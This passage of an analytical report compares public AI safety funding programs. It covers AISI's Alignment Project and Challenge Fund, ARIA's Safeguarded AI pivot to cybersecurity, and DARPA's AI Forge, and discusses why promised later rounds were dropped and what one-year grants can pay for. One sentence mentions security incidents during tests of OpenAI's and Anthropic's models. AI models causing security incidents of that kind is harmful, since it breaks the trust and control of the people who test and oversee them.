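Part of the subject moved to the Challenge Fund. The AI Security Institute's description of that fund mentions financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, as did the earlier program's. The fund was a poor substitute for the promised second phase, because the maximum grant was still £200,000 and businesses, which could apply to the first program, were not eligible. Applications were also due too early. Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's register of contract and grant opportunities, gives August 1, 2025 as the fund's closing date. The Systemic Safety projects were at most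 halfway through their planned year by then, so a team that wanted to continue had to apply before it knew its results.

The Challenge Fund's £5 million may have come from the £4.5 million that AISI had not yet offered for systemic safety, but this is a guess based on how close the amounts are. AISI doesn't promise a second window on its Challenge Fund page, so closing the fund after five months broke no commitment.

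### The Alignment Project's second round

The AI Security Institute made the firmest promise of another round. When it announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, it wrote that applications for the next round "will open this summer" and that it was optimistic about what the field could achieve with "sustained support". In March, the institute wrote slightly less firmly on the project's website that applications were "expected to reopen in summer 2026".

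By August the plan had changed. The AI Security Institute wrote that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run "further academic grant programs". No successor had appeared by early December.

The August notice does not rule out a new round in 2027. The British government's financial year starts in April, so a new fund could plausibly open then. If it kept to the pace of the first round, AISI would announce the winners in late October 2027, 20 months after it announced the first 60. A team whose one-year grant began in February 2026 would by then have gone eight months without that funding.

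#### Possible reasons

AISI's notice gives no reason for the change. The first explanation that comes to mind is that the people who ran the project left. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023, joined AISI as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced a move back to California "for family reasons" and plans for a new alignment nonprofit, while staying on as an adviser to the institute. The nonprofit launched in June 2026 as Sequent but was renamed Resolution because, as Irving explained two weeks later in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a software verification start-up already had that name. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Irving for its podcast, lists Irving as Resolution's cofounder and chief scientist.

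Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team also left to help found Resolution, and more researchers from the team would join them, according to Resolution's launch post. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile published by MATS, a training program for safety researchers. The project relies on AISI's own experts to coach applicants and advise the winners, so losing several of them while 60 projects were under way would make a second round harder to run.

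That is an inference from the dates, and no public source states that the departures caused the change. The change could instead have contributed to the departures, since staff who expected no second round had one less reason to stay. AISI has kept its alignment team. In October 2026, *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed a post in that team to lead work on the risks of AI agents, and invited interest from possible research directors.

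Priorities may also have changed. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had put governments under pressure to act. The budget package that followed in October favored security. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists money for cyber defense, a biosecurity laboratory and AISI, but no funding call for outside alignment research. The package came at least two months after AISI changed its plans, so it is weak evidence about that decision. But it makes a general shortage of money a less convincing reason for AISI to stay out of alignment grants in future.

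This particular fund could still have been short of money in the summer. Companies, charities and other governments paid for a large part of the first round, and AISI would have had to ask them again. Some may have preferred to give directly to organizations such as Resolution, or to see results first. AISI could easily clarify whether money was short, and the researchers who waited for the summer call can fairly expect it to.

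### Safeguarded AI

ARIA changed its plans more drastically than AISI and explained the changes much better. Safeguarded AI originally had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning that would use them, and applications. ARIA planned to fund the machine-learning part with a single grant of £18 million, nearly a third of the program's budget. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then opened the competition to everyone, with a deadline of October 1, 2025 (ARIA, 2025).

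Close to that deadline, ARIA stopped the competition. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with then programme director David Dalrymple, describes the decision. Dalrymple had told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select nobody, because AI companies' ordinary models would soon have many of the capabilities the winner was meant to develop. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

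The decision fits ARIA's own test for a program. Ammann's revised program thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, repeats that ARIA looks for capabilities "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". If companies were about to develop the capability anyway, £18 million of public money would have changed little.

ARIA next cut the applications part, which had paid teams to explore uses of the tools in industry. One team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, these first projects could run to their scheduled end, and a few with exceptional progress might get extensions, but ARIA dropped the planned second call. It had wanted to show that people could use powerful AI through a channel with safety guarantees instead of a general-purpose chatbot. That plan rested on the hypothesis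 that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", which ARIA now considers false, and a safe channel protects people much less if anyone can bypass it.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, replaced Dalrymple, who became its technical adviser. The revised thesis of May 2026 kept the work on mathematical tools, with no changes to those teams' contracts, and shifted the applied work towards cybersecurity. A cybersecurity call closed on July 1, and ARIA followed it with a rolling call for teams that use AI to write critical software and prove it secure. These teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks what they build. Applications for the first cycle were open from September 4 to October 31, with decisions due on November 30, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

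ARIA's choice looks reasonable on the evidence it had, and few public funders would admit so openly that their plan was out of date. But several teams had spent months preparing for a grant that no longer existed, and groups like SAILS lost the second phase they might have built towards. The new aim also does less to make AI models themselves trustworthy than the original plan would have done, though secure software for power grids is well worth having and attackers with AI make it more urgent. The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that ARIA may make no awards in a given cycle, so applicants can't count on the rolling call for steady funding.

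### DARPA's endings and AI Forge's cycles

Every DARPA program has a fixed term, so the end of one is little evidence about the agency's interest in the subject. DARPA continues a line of work by starting a new program under a new manager, as it did when SABER took up the battlefield problems that GARD had left open. The same researchers may not continue, however. GARD mostly paid researchers to build defenses, while SABER needs attackers, so a university group that did well in GARD had no obvious place in SABER.

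Another program can also use a program's results years later, which an evaluation done as the first program ends would miss. Dalrymple's leading idea for Safeguarded AI's new direction was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security. The idea draws on HACMS, a DARPA program that showed about a decade earlier that software proved correct in this way can be hard to break into. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

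AI Forge is the exception among DARPA's programs in planning repeat calls for proposals. Its Q&A for applicants says to expect one about every six months. Universities that lose or don't apply remain eligible, and may submit a revised idea if it fits one of the new cycle's challenges. DARPA plans to revise the agenda just as often, so the challenge a good proposal addressed could be dropped before the university can resubmit.

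Even with regular calls, a winning team that wants a second year would apparently have to compete again, because the Q&A doesn't mention renewals. To avoid a funding gap, it would have to apply well before its final demonstration. The first cycle's selection had already taken more than 90 days by late November. At that pace, a team with a 12-month project would need to submit its next abstract by month nine at the latest, and perhaps by month six if the call falls then. At six months, reviewers would be judging a half-finished project. Because each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, the team's second bid would also prevent anyone else at its university from applying.

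| Program | Later round promised or planned | Position in early December 2026 | Funder's stated reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLES | Second deadline, January 2024 | Held; call since archived | No change |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Larger grants after the first 20 | No call | None on record |
| Challenge Fund | None | Closed in August 2025 | No change |
| Alignment Project | Second round in summer 2026 | No call; "unlikely" in 2026 | None on record |
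| Safeguarded AI | Second phases for machine learning and applications | Both dropped; rolling call on cybersecurity | AI progressed faster than expected |
| DARPA's four earlier programs | None | Assured Autonomy and GARD over; AIQ and SABER still running | No change |
| AI Forge | A call about every six months | Second cycle in preparation | No change |

### What a one-year grant can pay for

AI Forge lets universities spend its 12-month awards on professors' salaries, relief from teaching, postdoctoral researchers, students' stipends and tuition, travel and subcontractors. This is enough for a group that already has its researchers. For example, a professor who teaches less for a year and two doctoral students can run a planned set of experiments and publish the code.

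A group that has to hire is in a much worse position. If the grant starts on January 1 and the professor advertises for a postdoctoral researcher that day, the successful candidate might start on May 1, which would be quick for a university. Only eight months of the grant would then remain, and the researcher would sensibly spend some of them looking for the next job. Many good candidates will not move to another city for such a short post.

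A one-year grant can't fund a new doctoral student through a degree, which takes at least three years in Britain and usually longer in the United States. It also can't pay for maintaining software after the project ends, or for testing whether a method that worked on this year's models still works on next year's. These limits matter most for newcomers, who also have to learn the field.

Longer grants, like those of SLES, avoid much of this problem. A laboratory that can't be sure of winning again can therefore benefit more from a single round of long grants than from several rounds of short ones.

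### One round or several?

There is a good case for holding one round and then pausing to reconsider. A funder entering a new field doesn't know who will apply or which topics will matter, and a single round is a fairly cheap way to find out. Pausing also makes it easier to change direction. If ARIA had awarded its £18 million grant a few months earlier, it would have had to consider an organization with staff and a contract, and Dalrymple's doubts might have come too late. Repeated rounds tend to create regular recipients, who are good at writing proposals for that funder and have a strong incentive to argue that their topic is still important.

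The first round is useful as a test only if someone uses the results. AISI now knows that hundreds of institutions want to do alignment research, and it has built a selection process and a list of reviewers. Much of this will be out of date if the next call is two years away. Gaps in funding would also discourage researchers from entering the field. A young medical statistician who expects alignment funding every year has good reason to spend six months learning the field, but if the second round is cancelled, it is safer to return to medical statistics.

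Resolution's founders make a different argument, which counts against scattered grants of either kind. They think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and point out that groups exchanging ideas only every six months would have few exchanges before then. They therefore want 40 to 80 people working closely together within two years. Large philanthropic grants suit such an organization better than annual competitions do. Resolution says Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant just six weeks after their first conversation.

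If they are right about the timing, this is a strong argument for having at least one such organization, but public rounds are still needed. Resolution says it doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentorship, and that recruiting experienced researchers may reduce the opportunities for beginners. Its founders call this effect unwelcome and ask for ideas. One obvious idea is university grants that last long enough to train a student, which public funders are well placed to provide.

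A funder can avoid both a single round and an open-ended commitment by making short first grants, setting aside money to extend the best of them, and fixing the date on which it will decide. The Systemic Safety Grants partly followed this design but had no public date for the second phase, which made that phase easy to delay. The decision should come about four months before the first grants end, so that teams can keep their staff. AISI would then have to judge unfinished work, but it already gets much of the information it would need from monthly milestone reports.

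AISI also has a quicker option than a new call. It could ask for short updates from the teams behind the 41 proposals it rejected after full review, and fund the proposals that still make sense. They are more than a year old, so a few will be out of date and some teams will have found other funding, but the rest could start within weeks.
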